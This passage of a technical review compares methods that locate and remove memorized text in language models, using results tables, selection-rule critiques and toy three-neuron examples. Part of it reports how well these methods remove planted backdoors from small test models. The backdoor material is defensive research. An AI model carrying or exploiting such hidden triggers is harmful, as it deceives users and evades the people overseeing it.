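| Activations | 0.00 / 87.41 | 0.00 / 96.36 | 0.00 / 58.91 | 100.00 / 63.24 |
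| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 87.70 | 0.00 / 95.50 | 0.00 / 64.50 | 100.00 / 63.08 |
| Zero-Out | 29.25 / 92.87 | 99.46 / 96.98 | 0.00 / 57.29 | 100.00 / 63.03 |
| *Weights* | | | | |
| Greedy | 5.98 / 95.88 | 98.56 / 96.74 | 0.00 / 70.90 | 95.12 / 105.21 |
| SOU | 0.81 / 87.02 | 49.14 / 76.11 | 1.34 / 58.89 | 100.00 / 63.13 |
| Durable | 0.76 / 94.27 | 28.03 / 85.83 | 0.24 / 58.82 | 93.50 / 189.96 |
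| Durable-agg | 0.98 / 94.34 | 24.69 / 86.18 | 0.36 / 71.53 | 100.00 / 612.46 |
| Subnet | 0.82 / 92.83 | 1.10 / 61.63 | 0.00 / 60.44 | 96.83 / 109.78 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.06 / 96.11 | 0.00 / 96.79 | 0.00 / 57.18 | 0.00 / 71.86 |

For noise sequences in the language model, searching for weights instead of neurons brings almost no benefit. All five neuron methods remove every noise sequence, and Zero-Out raises perplexity only from 56.87 to 57.29, nearly matching BalancedSubnet's 57.18. Zero-Out is also faster here, taking 27 seconds compared with 93 for BalancedSubnet, because the model is small and has few neurons to test.

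The backdoors in the language model produce the largest difference. All five neuron methods leave 100% of them working, while BalancedSubnet removes them all. This comes at a cost, since perplexity rises from 63.15 to 71.86, or by about 14%. (The entries for Slimming and Zero-Out are identical here, even in running time, so one of them may be a copying error.)

The other five weight methods also fail, leaving at least 93.5% of these backdoors in place, and four of the five seriously damage the model. Durable triples the perplexity, and Durable-agg raises it almost tenfold without removing any backdoors. If searching for individual weights were enough, at least one of these methods should have done better than the neuron methods.

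Neuron methods can remove a backdoor in other models. In the number model, for example, Activations removes every backdoor and lowers accuracy only from 96.97% to 96.36%. BalancedSubnet does slightly better, with an accuracy of 96.79%. It also has the best combination of removal and accuracy on the noisy number sequences, where Activations lowers accuracy by almost ten points. BalancedSubnet was the most consistent method when Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 2 to 16 layers and at four stages of training.

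### Removal and damage in Pythia

For the larger models, the researchers used the 505 sequences that Chang and colleagues had collected for each of Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, but applied a stricter criterion, requiring the model to reproduce a 40-token suffix exactly from a 32-token prefix. Pythia-6.9B did this for 451 of its 505 sequences (89.31%), and Pythia-2.8B for 270 (53.47%). The researchers left out Integrated Gradients, Zero-Out and SOU because these methods would have needed too much time or memory.

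| Method | Pythia-2.8B: still recited | Perplexity | Pythia-6.9B: still recited | Perplexity | Time for Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 53.47% | 21.98 | 89.31% | 19.46 | – |
| *Neurons* | | | | | |
| Hard Concrete | 8.71% | 31.75 | 13.66% | 26.98 | 58 seconds |
| Slimming | 31.88% | 23.22 | 58.02% | 20.14 | 6 seconds |
| Activations | 8.91% | 27.90 | 7.13% | 25.53 | 21 seconds |
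| *Weights* | | | | | |
| Greedy | 4.36% | 32.35 | 1.39% | 34.57 | 10 hours |
| Durable | 6.93% | 35.49 | 6.14% | 33.06 | 10 seconds |
| Durable-agg | 4.95% | 48.00 | 4.55% | 38.69 | 7 minutes |
| Subnet | 9.90% | 30.08 | 3.17% | 29.41 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.11% | 23.02 | 6.53% | 22.73 | 4 minutes |

BalancedSubnet reduces the number of recited sequences in Pythia-6.9B from 451 to 33 and raises perplexity by 17%, from 19.46 to 22.73. Greedy leaves only 7 sequences but raises perplexity by 78%. Subnet leaves 16 and raises perplexity by 51%. These perplexities aren't comparable with those in the deletion benchmark, which used a different sample of text, on which the unmodified Pythia-6.9B had a perplexity of 5.24.

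Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that weight methods are better than neuron methods at removing memorized text. This is true of Pythia-6.9B if only removal counts, since every weight method leaves less than 7% of the sequences memorized and every neuron method leaves more. But Activations, the simplest neuron method, does less damage to both Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B than any weight method except BalancedSubnet. In Pythia-2.8B, it also removes more memorized text than Subnet. Activations was the weakest method in the deletion benchmark, which removed one sequence at a time.

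BalancedSubnet and Subnet removed roughly 2% to 10% of the weights in the Pythia models, whereas the other weight methods removed less than 0.01%. In Pythia-6.9B, 2% is 138 million weights, or about 270,000 for each of the 505 short sequences, so it is hard to say that these two methods located the sequences precisely.

However, fewer weights may matter than the count suggests. The experimenter sets the number to remove in advance, and the mask has to reach it even if removing far fewer would stop the recitations. BalancedSubnet could fill the rest of its quota with weights that hardly affect anything, and the protective term would favor those weights. Restoring the removed weights in small groups would show how many the result depends on.

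### How the researchers chose the best runs

Each row in the tables comes from the best of several runs with different settings. For the Pythia models, Sakarvadia and colleagues scored each run by adding the percentage change in memorization to the percentage change in perplexity, plus a penalty of 100 if memorization hadn't fallen. They excluded runs with a perplexity of 500 or more and chose the run with the lowest score.

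For Pythia-6.9B, BalancedSubnet scores best, with −92.7 + 16.8 = −75.9. Activations is second with −60.8, followed by Hard Concrete with −46.1 and Subnet with −45.3. Greedy scores only −20.8, although it removes the most.

This rule arbitrarily gives a 1% rise in perplexity the same weight as a 1% fall in memorization. A developer who could accept only a 5% rise in perplexity would choose different runs, and possibly a different method. The Slimming run listed for Pythia-6.9B left 58% of the sequences memorized and raised perplexity by only 3.5%, so it was a much gentler intervention than those in the surrounding rows.

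The methods also differed in how many combinations of settings were tried: 72 for BalancedSubnet, 24 for Subnet, 18 each for Hard Concrete and Slimming, six for Durable, five for Activations and one for Greedy. The best of 72 runs will tend to look better than the best of five, even if the methods are equally good. The paper doesn't describe setting aside sequences for choosing the settings, and the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of sequences out of 505, so the final test evidently covered the whole collection. Chang and colleagues did set aside five sequences for tuning.

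The researchers used a similar rule for the small language models, with an added limit on running time. This rule helps explain the neuron methods' failures on backdoors. With the penalty of 100, a run that removed every backdoor would have ranked above a run that removed none, unless removing them roughly tripled the perplexity. If the researchers applied the rule as they describe it, none of the settings they tried for the neuron methods removed the backdoors with a smaller increase in perplexity than that.

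### Finer units or a protective term?

Subnet and BalancedSubnet both train a mask over individual weights. They differ only in the term that protects the model's performance on other text, so comparing them is the best available test of that term's effect.

In Pythia-6.9B, the term reduces the rise in perplexity from 9.95 to 3.27, but the number of sequences still recited increases from 16 to 33. In Pythia-2.8B, it reduces the rise from 8.10 to 1.04, and slightly fewer sequences are still recited. The effect is even larger for backdoors in the number model, where accuracy is 61.63% with Subnet and 96.79% with BalancedSubnet. BalancedSubnet was tried with three times as many settings, which may explain some of the improvement but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

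The term even improves removal in the language model with backdoors, where Subnet leaves 96.83% and BalancedSubnet leaves none. This seems odd, because Subnet trains only for removal. A likely explanation is that some Subnet runs removed the backdoors but damaged the model so badly that the selection rule rejected them.

A protective term isn't enough by itself, though. Greedy also has one, but it does more damage than Subnet in both Pythia models. This could be because Greedy ranks weights by their gradients instead of training a mask, or because it had only one setting.

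The evidence that searching for individual weights helps is much weaker. Without a term that protects other text, weight methods do no better overall than neuron methods, as the results for Activations show. The decisive experiment would train a mask over neurons with the same two terms as BalancedSubnet. If it did as well, searching for individual weights would be unnecessary. Sakarvadia and colleagues didn't include such a method, so every method in their comparison that protects other text also selects weights rather than neurons.

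The two groups of methods may also have searched different parts of the model. The neuron methods cover only feed-forward layers, but the published pseudocode for the weight methods loops over all the model's parameters, which would include attention weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes BalancedSubnet as a mask over feed-forward weights, so the search may have been narrower than the pseudocode suggests. If it did include attention, part of any advantage for the weight methods could come from the wider search.

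Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that BalancedSubnet also succeeds because it ranks weights across the whole model, but their pseudocode removes a quota from each layer. Comparing the two versions of Durable tests this idea directly, and ranking across the whole model doesn't help there. In both Pythia models, Durable-agg removes slightly more than Durable but raises perplexity considerably more.

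### Later tests of BalancedSubnet

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) reports very different figures for the same Pythia models. BalancedSubnet leaves 86.73% of the memorized sequences in Pythia-6.9B, with a perplexity of 17.15, lower than the unmodified model's. In Pythia-2.8B it leaves only 5.94%, but perplexity rises from 21.75 to 31.52. It seems to have removed too few weights from the 6.9B model and too many from the 2.8B model, so the settings may explain the disagreement.

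The newer table may also be unreliable, because it isn't clear how many of its entries come from new runs. Its running time for BalancedSubnet on Pythia-6.9B is 233.42 seconds, the same as in the 2024 paper, although the other figures in the entry differ. It also gives the same perplexity and running time for Integrated Gradients on language backdoors as for Greedy on language noise.

The discrepancy affects how the newer method compares with BalancedSubnet. Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the model's internal signals during generation instead of changing its weights, and only at positions where a detector responds strongly. On Pythia-6.9B, 6.96% of the sequences remain after this correction, and perplexity is 29.15. The method removes far more sequences than BalancedSubnet does in their own results, but the 2024 results for BalancedSubnet, 6.53% and 22.73, are better on both measures.

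Merullo and colleagues tested BalancedSubnet on OLMo-2 7B, a newer model with public training data. They collected 1,000 memorized passages, removed near-duplicates, trained the mask on half and tested it on the other half. Exact recitation of the held-out passages fell from 99.9% to 6.0%, while perplexity rose from 19.04 to 23.59. The mask removed 0.15% of the weights it covered, much less than in the Pythia models.

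This result is good for someone who wants a model to stop reciting in general, but it is a serious problem for localization. BalancedSubnet had no information about the held-out passages, yet removing the weights it selected stopped the model from reciting nearly all of them. Those weights are probably part of a mechanism that many recitations share, and they can't be a store specific to the passages used in the search. In the deletion benchmark, the held-out passages would have been negative sequences, and BalancedSubnet would have erased almost all of them.

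The effect was weaker on 512 historical quotations, of which the model still completed 60.0% exactly. Merullo and colleagues take this as evidence that BalancedSubnet generalizes poorly to unfamiliar kinds of text. But the model had to produce only 8 tokens of each quotation, compared with 48 of each other passage. If every token had an independent 94% chance of being right, the model would complete about 61% of 8-token suffixes and 5% of 48-token ones. The difference in length could therefore explain most of the gap in exact completions.

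It can't explain why two other edits did much better on the same quotations. Both remove directions in a weight matrix, which are patterns across many weights. One, called K-FAC after the approximation it uses, keeps the directions along which the average loss curves most sharply and removes the flatter ones. The reasoning is that many texts depend on the sharply curved directions, while each memorized text depends on directions of its own, which look flat on average. The other uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into components, and removes the weakest ones.

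| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Held-out passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value decomposition | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Neither edit needs memorized sequences to calculate its directions, although the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit. Both suppress recitation at least as well as BalancedSubnet without identifying where any particular passage is stored. In the smaller OLMo-2 1B, both again did better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations but resulted in slightly higher perplexity.

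Merullo and colleagues also found damage that perplexity doesn't measure. After the K-FAC edit, the 7B model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning but only 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. After the BalancedSubnet edit, the model produced mostly nonsense when prompted with memorized text, and sometimes when prompted with ordinary text. The training objective may contribute to this, because it rewards ever higher loss on memorized sequences, even after the model has stopped reciting them.

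## Why do the methods and the tests disagree?

Chang and colleagues conclude that their two benchmarks rank the five methods alike, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients, and Activations last. They take this as a sign that both tests measure the same ability. The comparison uses recall in the injection benchmark and loss on the target in the deletion benchmark, but leaves out damage to other text. Even on these two measures, the rankings agree better at the top than at the bottom.

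The table ranks the methods from best to worst in each test. In the injection test, the researchers trained 0.1% of the neurons, and each method selected 0.1%. In the deletion test, they ablated 0.1%. The last column counts the pairs of methods whose order differs between the two tests.

| Model | Injection | Deletion | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Hard Concrete, Slimming, Zero-Out, Integrated Gradients, Activations | The same order | 0 of 10 |
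| Pythia-2.8B | Hard Concrete, Slimming, Activations, Integrated Gradients, Zero-Out | Hard Concrete, Slimming, Integrated Gradients, Zero-Out, Activations | 2 of 10 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Slimming, Hard Concrete, Activations, Integrated Gradients | Hard Concrete, Slimming, Integrated Gradients, Activations | 2 of 6 |

In both Pythia models, Activations is better than Integrated Gradients at finding injected neurons but worse at erasing natural text. In Pythia-6.9B, it finds 34.0% of the trained neurons and Integrated Gradients finds 29.3%, a gap of more than three standard errors. Ablating the neurons it picks lowers accuracy on the target by 11.5 points, compared with 16.9 for Integrated Gradients. Which method finds more injected neurons also depends on the size of the injection. When the researchers train 1% of the neurons in the same model, Integrated Gradients does better on the shortest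 list, with 12.8% against 7.9%.

Chang and colleagues ran significance tests only for the mask methods against Integrated Gradients, so the order of the other three methods is less certain. That order also depends on how they measure erasure. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the 0.5% of neurons selected with Zero-Out lowers token accuracy slightly more than ablating those selected with Activations (25.9 points against 25.5). But ablating the Activations neurons moves the text further from the original, by 52 characters compared with 45.

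Sakarvadia and colleagues found a larger reversal. In Pythia-6.9B, Activations does better than Hard Concrete on both measures. After Activations, the model still recites 7.13% of the sequences and has a perplexity of 25.53, compared with 13.66% and 26.98 after Hard Concrete. In Pythia-2.8B, the model still recites 45 sequences after Activations and 44 after Hard Concrete, but Activations raises perplexity by 5.9 and Hard Concrete by 9.8.

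### Five methods on three neurons

A small example shows how reasonable methods can reach different answers. Suppose a model has to produce one memorized token using three neurons in the same feed-forward layer. Neurons *a* and *b* each have an activation of 1, neuron *c* has an activation of 5, and all three output vectors have a length of 1. The probability of the correct token is

P = min(1, a + b)

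Either *a* or *b* is enough to produce the token, and *c* has no effect on it. Real models are more complicated, but they also contain neurons that can substitute for each other.

When Zero-Out ablates *a*, P = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the loss doesn't change. Ablating *b* alone or *c* alone doesn't change it either. All three neurons score 0, so the scores don't distinguish the two that produce the token from the irrelevant one.

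The Activations method multiplies each activation by the length of the output vector. This gives scores of 1, 1 and 5, so it ranks the irrelevant neuron first.

Integrated Gradients scales the whole layer up from zero. At a fraction α of the real activations, P = min(1, 2α). The gradient for *a* and *b* is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each gets a score of 0.5, while neuron *c* gets 0. The scores add up to 1, the full rise in probability.

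Slimming adjusts three mask values, all starting at 1, to minimize

−log min(1, m_a + m_b) + λ(m_a + m_b + m_c)

At first only the penalty has any effect, because slightly lowering m_a and m_b leaves the probability at 1. m_a, m_b and m_c shrink together until they reach 0.5. If λ is below 1, lowering m_a or m_b further would increase the memorization loss by more than it reduced the penalty, so those two stay at 0.5 while m_c continues to 0. Slimming therefore ends up with the same scores as Integrated Gradients.

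A sparse on/off mask is trained with a fixed penalty, λ, for each component it keeps. Keeping both *a* and *b* adds 2λ, while keeping only one adds λ and lets the model recite the token just as well. The best mask therefore keeps only one of them, and which one is random. Hard Concrete approximates such a mask, although its random switches and graded final scores could make the outcome less extreme.

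| Method | *a* | *b* | *c* | Effect of ablating the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Out | 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on how the program breaks the tie |
| Activations | 1 | 1 | 5 | None |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Erases the token |
| Slimming | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Erases the token |
| Sparse on/off mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | Depends on how the program breaks the tie between *b* and *c* |

If the experimenter ablates only one neuron, the model still produces the token, whichever method picked the neuron. This includes the neuron that the on/off mask kept, which is sufficient for the recitation but not necessary, because the other neuron can produce the token without it.

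### Backups and partners

The example also shows how the two benchmarks can give different results for the same list of neurons. Suppose the researchers stored the token in *a* and *b*, and a method returns *a* and *c*. The list has a recall of 50%, but ablating it erases nothing. If the formula were P = a × b instead, the model would need both *a* and *b*. Recall would still be 50%, but ablating the same list would erase the token completely.

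Recall rises by the same amount with each trained neuron a method finds. Erasure can stay near zero until the method has found every neuron, when the neurons back each other up, or be complete after it finds just one, when the sequence depends on all of them. Real models seem to contain both arrangements, since Shilov and colleagues found groups of neurons of each kind in Llama-3.1-8B.

Integrated Gradients gives the neurons the same scores in both arrangements. With P = a × b, the gradient for *a* at fraction α is α, which averages 0.5 along the path, and the same is true of *b*. The partners therefore each score 0.5, as the backups did. Zero-Out gives the backups a score of 0 and the partners an infinite score, because ablating either partner reduces the probability to zero.

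The difference between sufficiency and necessity similarly affects trained masks. When either of two neurons is enough to produce the sequence, a mask can keep just one, but it must remove both to stop the sequence. When both are needed, a mask must keep both but can remove just one. Slimming and Hard Concrete are trained to find a set to keep, while the weight masks Subnet and BalancedSubnet are trained to find a set to remove.

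Slimming and Hard Concrete erase the most in Chang and colleagues' deletion benchmark, although the neurons they find should be poor choices for ablation if recitation relies mostly on backups. Perhaps few of these neurons have a complete backup, or perhaps the lists are long enough to include the backups. Ablating a list a few neurons at a time would help to decide between these explanations. If the list includes the backups, recitation should change little at first and then drop suddenly.

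Testing every combination of neurons directly is infeasible. Pythia-6.9B has about 137 billion pairs of feed-forward neurons. At the speed Zero-Out reached in that model, testing every pair would take about 250 years for one sequence, and would still miss a group of three neurons that back each other up. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account of *n* components would require running the model once for each of their 2ⁿ combinations.

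### Backups in different layers

Chang and colleagues believe that the mask methods do better because they mask many neurons at once, while the other methods consider each neuron individually. This describes Zero-Out well but is only partly right for Integrated Gradients, which gave credit to both *a* and *b* because it scales all the neurons in a layer together.

The method would have missed *a* and *b* if they had been in different layers. Suppose *b* is in a later layer and its activation doesn't depend on *a*. When the method scales *a* from 0 to 1, *b* stays at 1, so P never changes and *a* scores 0. When it scales the later layer, *b* scores 0 for the same reason.

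This could explain some of the gap in the injection benchmark, where the researchers train each sentence into neurons scattered across all the layers. The more layers a model has, the more of a neuron's potential backups will be in other layers. When the researchers train 1% of the neurons and the methods select 1%, Hard Concrete finds 2.4 times as many of the trained neurons as Integrated Gradients in GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The ratio is about 3 in the two Pythia models, which have 32 layers, and about 7 in GPT2-XL, which has 48. Four models are too few to be sure, especially since they also differ in width and training data. Running Integrated Gradients with every layer scaled at once would test this directly.

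Backups in other layers may also help explain why Activations beats Integrated Gradients at finding injected neurons in the Pythia models. Activations doesn't measure a neuron's effect, so a backup can't hide the neuron from it. The injection may also have made the trained vectors longer (see the section on injection), which would give Activations a further advantage that it lacks on naturally memorized text. Repeating the test without vector length in the formula would show how much the length matters.

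### Why Activations did well in the later test

Neuron *c* shows the basic weakness of Activations, which is that an active neuron is not necessarily relevant. Given this weakness, the method did surprisingly better than Hard Concrete in the Pythia results of Sakarvadia and colleagues, but several differences between the experiments favor Activations.

They removed all the memorized sequences together, whereas Chang and colleagues erased one at a time and counted any forgetting of the others as damage. A neuron that is active in hundreds of memorized sequences is a bad choice for erasing one of them, but may be a good choice for erasing them all.

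They also counted a sequence as recited only if the model reproduced 40 tokens exactly, which hides large differences in erasure. In the earlier benchmark, ablating 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B reduced token accuracy to about 73% with Activations and 42% with Hard Concrete. At 73%, a 40-token suffix has about 11 wrong tokens on average, so most suffixes would fail an exact match under either method. Hard Concrete's greater erasure would then have little effect on the scores, and the comparison would depend mainly on general damage, where Activations already did better than Hard Concrete in both Pythia models.

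The number of ablated neurons also differs. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried ablating up to 10% of neurons and chose the best result for each method. Most neuron methods removed about 4% to 6%, roughly ten times the largest share in the deletion benchmark. In Pythia-6.9B, 5% is about 26,000 neurons. A method that removes that many can include a lot of irrelevant neurons and still remove the important ones.

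Insufficient tuning probably hurt the mask methods' results. For Hard Concrete and Slimming, the researchers list only two settings that they varied: the share of neurons to remove and the number of training passes (1, 10 or 20). The list doesn't include the penalty strength, the size of the training steps or Hard Concrete's temperature, although Chang and colleagues had found both methods sensitive to their settings and had tuned those settings for each model. Activations has nothing to tune except the share of neurons. The later result is therefore good evidence that Activations works well and takes little compute when removing many sequences at once, but it is weak evidence that Activations locates any one of them better.

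### Baselines, quotas and other text

Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients both measure a neuron's importance relative to an activation of zero. A different baseline can change the ranking. Suppose neurons *a* and *b* in the original example have average activations of 0.8 and 0 on ordinary text. If Integrated Gradients starts from these averages, the probability rises from 0.8 to 1 in the first sixth of the path and then stays there. Neuron *a* scores 0.2 × 1/6 ≈ 0.03 and *b* scores 1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.17, which is five times as high. The two were tied when the baseline was zero.

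Both answers are valid. The zero baseline shows which neurons the model uses to produce the token, and the average baseline shows which ones distinguish this text from others. The deletion benchmark sets neurons to zero, so it may favor methods that also score neurons by setting them to zero. The injection benchmark doesn't have this bias, because its answer key doesn't depend on any ablation.

The quota of neurons per layer also affects how the methods rank. The rankings are broadly consistent whether the top neurons are selected in each layer or in the whole model, as Chang and colleagues report, but Hard Concrete does worse relative to some other methods without the quota. In GPT-2 with 0.1% of neurons trained, it leads Zero-Out by 56.4% to 54.1% with a quota and trails it by 51.2% to 57.4% without one. On the longest list for Pythia-6.9B, it leads Slimming by 82.3% to 71.0% with a quota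 and trails it by 55.8% to 64.3% without one. On the shortest list for that model, removing the quota shrinks Activations' lead over Integrated Gradients from 4.7 points to 1.5.

Which neurons a method selects can also depend on whether it protects other text. In the version of the example where the model needs both neurons, suppose that *a* also helps it write ordinary English. Ablating either neuron erases the token. A search based only on the memorized text could select either one, while a search with a protective term like BalancedSubnet's will select *b*. Both searches score the same on erasure, but the first may do much more damage. When *a* and *b* are backups, no protective term can avoid the damage, because erasing the token requires ablating both.

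### How mask training relates to gradients

Gradient methods and trained masks look like different approaches, but Arora and colleagues proved a link between them for their own mask method, Matryoshka Attribution. The method gives every component of the model a score *s*, which starts at zero. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a budget *k* at random, between one component and all but one.
2. Set each component's switch to sigmoid(s + c), choosing the constant *c* so that all the switches add up to *k*.
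3. Run the model with each component's output mixed according to its switch. A switch of 0.7 keeps 70% of the component's own value and takes the other 30% from a run on a different input.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss.

A component with a higher score keeps more of its own value at every budget, so the method learns one ranking that works for both small and large sets of components. It needs no sparsity penalty because the budget already limits how many components can keep their values.

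In the three-neuron example, with replacement values of zero, all the switches are equal at first. If the budget is 1, each is one third open and the probability is 2/3. Only opening *a* or *b* further would raise the probability. Because the switches have to add up to the budget, the training step raises the scores of *a* and *b* equally and lowers the score of *c*. After this step the ranking is the same as that of Integrated Gradients, with *a* and *b* tied above *c*. If the budget is 2, the probability is already 1 and the step changes nothing.

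The proof extends this to any number of components. After the first step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to a form of Integrated Gradients, minus the average over all components. Subtracting the average doesn't change the ranking. This form weights a point at fraction *t* of the path by 6t(1 − t), so the middle counts most. All the components, including those in different layers, move along the path together, so the method can detect the kind of backup that layer-by-layer Integrated Gradients misses.

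The result depends on the training procedure. Adam, the optimizer used in most of the experiments, divides each step by the size of the gradient plus a small constant. If the constant is very small, the first step reflects only whether a component's effect is above or below average, not how large that effect is. A larger constant restores the link to Integrated Gradients.

The proof also doesn't cover Slimming or Hard Concrete. Slimming starts from the intact model, where its first gradient for each neuron is the activation times the local gradient. This product fails when the probability has already levelled off (see the section on the scoring methods). In the three-neuron example, it is zero for every neuron, and Slimming finds *a* and *b* only because the penalty pushes the model away from that flat region. Any advantage of Slimming over gradient methods must therefore come from later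 training steps.

### The leading method on a different test

Matryoshka Attribution led the circuit ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) when its paper appeared in September 2026, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. MIB doesn't test memorized text. Its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people in a sentence received something, and it uses four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

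For each task, MIB keeps the components a method ranks highest and replaces the others with values from a contrasting input. It then measures how strongly the model still prefers the correct answer to the answer that fits the contrasting input. A result of 0 means the preference is no stronger than with every component replaced, and 1 means it is as strong as in the full model. The final score is roughly the average of these results as the share of components kept ranges from 0.1% to 100%.

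A score of 5.6 therefore means that the reduced models gave the correct answer a much larger advantage than the full model did. This is an impressive optimization result, but a strange one for a measure of faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage has no upper limit and that large sets dominate the average. They add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the correct answer wins and gives small sets more weight. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution beats Integrated Gradients or comes close behind it, depending on the kind of component.

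The two measures also rank other methods differently. Two older mask methods, each trained at one fixed level of sparsity, did well on the original measure but had lower compactness than a single activation-times-gradient calculation. Raising the sparsity penalty improved their compactness but lowered their score on the original measure. Combining masks trained at several sparsity levels improved both scores, though not enough to match Matryoshka Attribution, and required about 50 times as much computation.

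The methods ranked attention heads similarly and clearly disagreed only about feed-forward blocks. On those blocks, the weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka Attribution, while the stronger gradient methods, the older masks and direct intervention mostly agreed with it. Chang and colleagues searched for memorized text only in feed-forward neurons, so their benchmarks focus on the part of the model where the choice of method may matter most.

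MIB also tests sufficiency, since it keeps the selected components and replaces the rest. A method could lead MIB by finding one neuron from every pair of backups, but those neurons would be useless for deletion. Matryoshka Attribution leads MIB, but Arora and colleagues did not test it on memorized sequences. Its lead is a reason to try it on the injection and deletion benchmarks, but doesn't predict how well it would do on them.

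### A limit on what the scores can predict

If an attribution method is both complete and linear, its scores may predict a model's response to local changes no better than chance, according to Arora and colleagues' summary of a result proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024). A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the real input and at the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each component, every component gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties.

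A case with one neuron shows how completeness can hide the answer. Let the neuron's activation be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two models:

f(x) = min(1, 2x)  and  g(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real activation, so a complete method has to give the neuron a score of 1 in each model. But halving the activation leaves the first output at 1 and reduces the second to 0, so you can't predict the effect of halving from the score alone.

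The theorem shows that completeness doesn't guarantee that a method's scores will predict the effect of an ablation. It doesn't imply that such methods usually fail, and Integrated Gradients beat random selection in every one of Chang and colleagues' injection tests.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution because the method is neither complete nor linear. It isn't complete because adding the same number to every score leaves the switches unchanged, so the scores have no fixed total. They consider it more important that the method trains directly on the outcome of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

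The second argument is stronger, because a method can be poor even when the theorem doesn't apply to it. Activations isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it still chose the irrelevant neuron in the example. However, training on the outcome helps only if it's the right outcome. A mask trained to preserve a recitation identifies components that are enough to produce it. Someone who wants to delete the text needs a mask trained on deletion, with a penalty for harming whatever they want to keep.

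### When the conclusion changes with the method

Outside memorization, the choice of attribution method has changed what researchers conclude about a model. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, ablated the top fraction, and compared the damage on held-out sentences in the two languages.

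Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. From these results, Chinese seems much easier to localize. The researchers then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by how differently they activate for the two languages. With this ranking, each effect was significant in seven of the nine models.

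Wu and colleagues say that the asymmetry "flips", but with equal counts, "disappears" would be more accurate. The test set had only 12 sentences per language, so some of the change may be noise. Under the original ranking, the sum of the two effects was significantly positive in all 17 models, a result that doesn't depend on either language passing its own test. This supports the existence of some language-specific structure, but not the claim that Chinese is easier to locate.

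## Can one memorized sequence be separated from the others?

Ablating the 0.5% of GPT2-XL's neurons that Hard Concrete selects for one target lowers accuracy on the negative sequences by 4.8 points on average, but the drop is much larger for some sequences than for others. Chang and colleagues show this with a confusion matrix, a grid of changes in token accuracy with a row for each erased sequence and a column for each tested sequence. If a method located every sequence perfectly, only the diagonal cells, where the erased and tested sequences are the same, would show a loss.

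Hard Concrete's matrix also shows that erasing one sequence can lower accuracy on others, mostly related texts. Erasing one mailing address substantially lowers accuracy on other mailing addresses. Erasing text from poems, Shakespeare or the Bible also lowers accuracy on the others. Hard Concrete also finds a small set of neurons that the model needs to recall both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

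Averaging over all the negatives hides these patterns because each group is small. For example, the GPT2-XL collection has only seven sequences with contact details. If erasing one of them lowered accuracy on the other six by 30 points each, the average drop in accuracy would increase by less than 2 points.

Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may be too imprecise to find the neurons specific to one sequence, or the model may use the same neurons to memorize several related sequences, which could make perfect localization impossible. They point out that several web pages quote different poems and books together. If GPT-2's training data contained many such pages, the model could have learned the quotations as a group.

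### Imprecise methods or shared neurons?

The other methods produce similar confusion matrices. Since methods such as Activations and Integrated Gradients calculate their scores quite differently, the damage is less likely to come from one method's formula. But all five methods use only the target sequence, so they could all select neurons that the model needs for every address, even if each address also had neurons of its own.

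Two memorized sequences can share neurons and still be separable. Suppose the model needs neurons 1 and 2 to recite address A, and neurons 2 and 3 to recite address B. A method that correctly identifies the neurons A depends on will return neurons 1 and 2, and ablating both erases both addresses. But ablating neuron 1 alone would erase A and leave B intact. The two addresses would be inseparable only if every ablation that erased A also removed something B needs.

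Researchers could look for separable cases using the lists the methods already produce. They would start with the neurons located for sequence A, leave out any that also appear on sequence B's list, and ablate the rest. If the model lost A and kept B, the damage to B was avoidable. If it kept A, the result would be less conclusive, because another set of neurons might still separate the two.

A more thorough search would train a mask to erase A while penalizing any loss on other memorized addresses. BalancedSubnet's protective term covers only ordinary text, so it doesn't do this. The researchers would also have to test the mask on addresses they hadn't used to train it, because it might protect only the ones in the penalty.

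It would also help to know which tokens the model loses. One sequence Pythia memorized includes "New York, NY 10018". If erasing a different address makes the model miss "NY", it has lost some of its general knowledge of addresses, whereas if it misses "10018", it has lost a detail of this address. Chang and colleagues report accuracy over whole suffixes, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

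### Repeated stories and random strings

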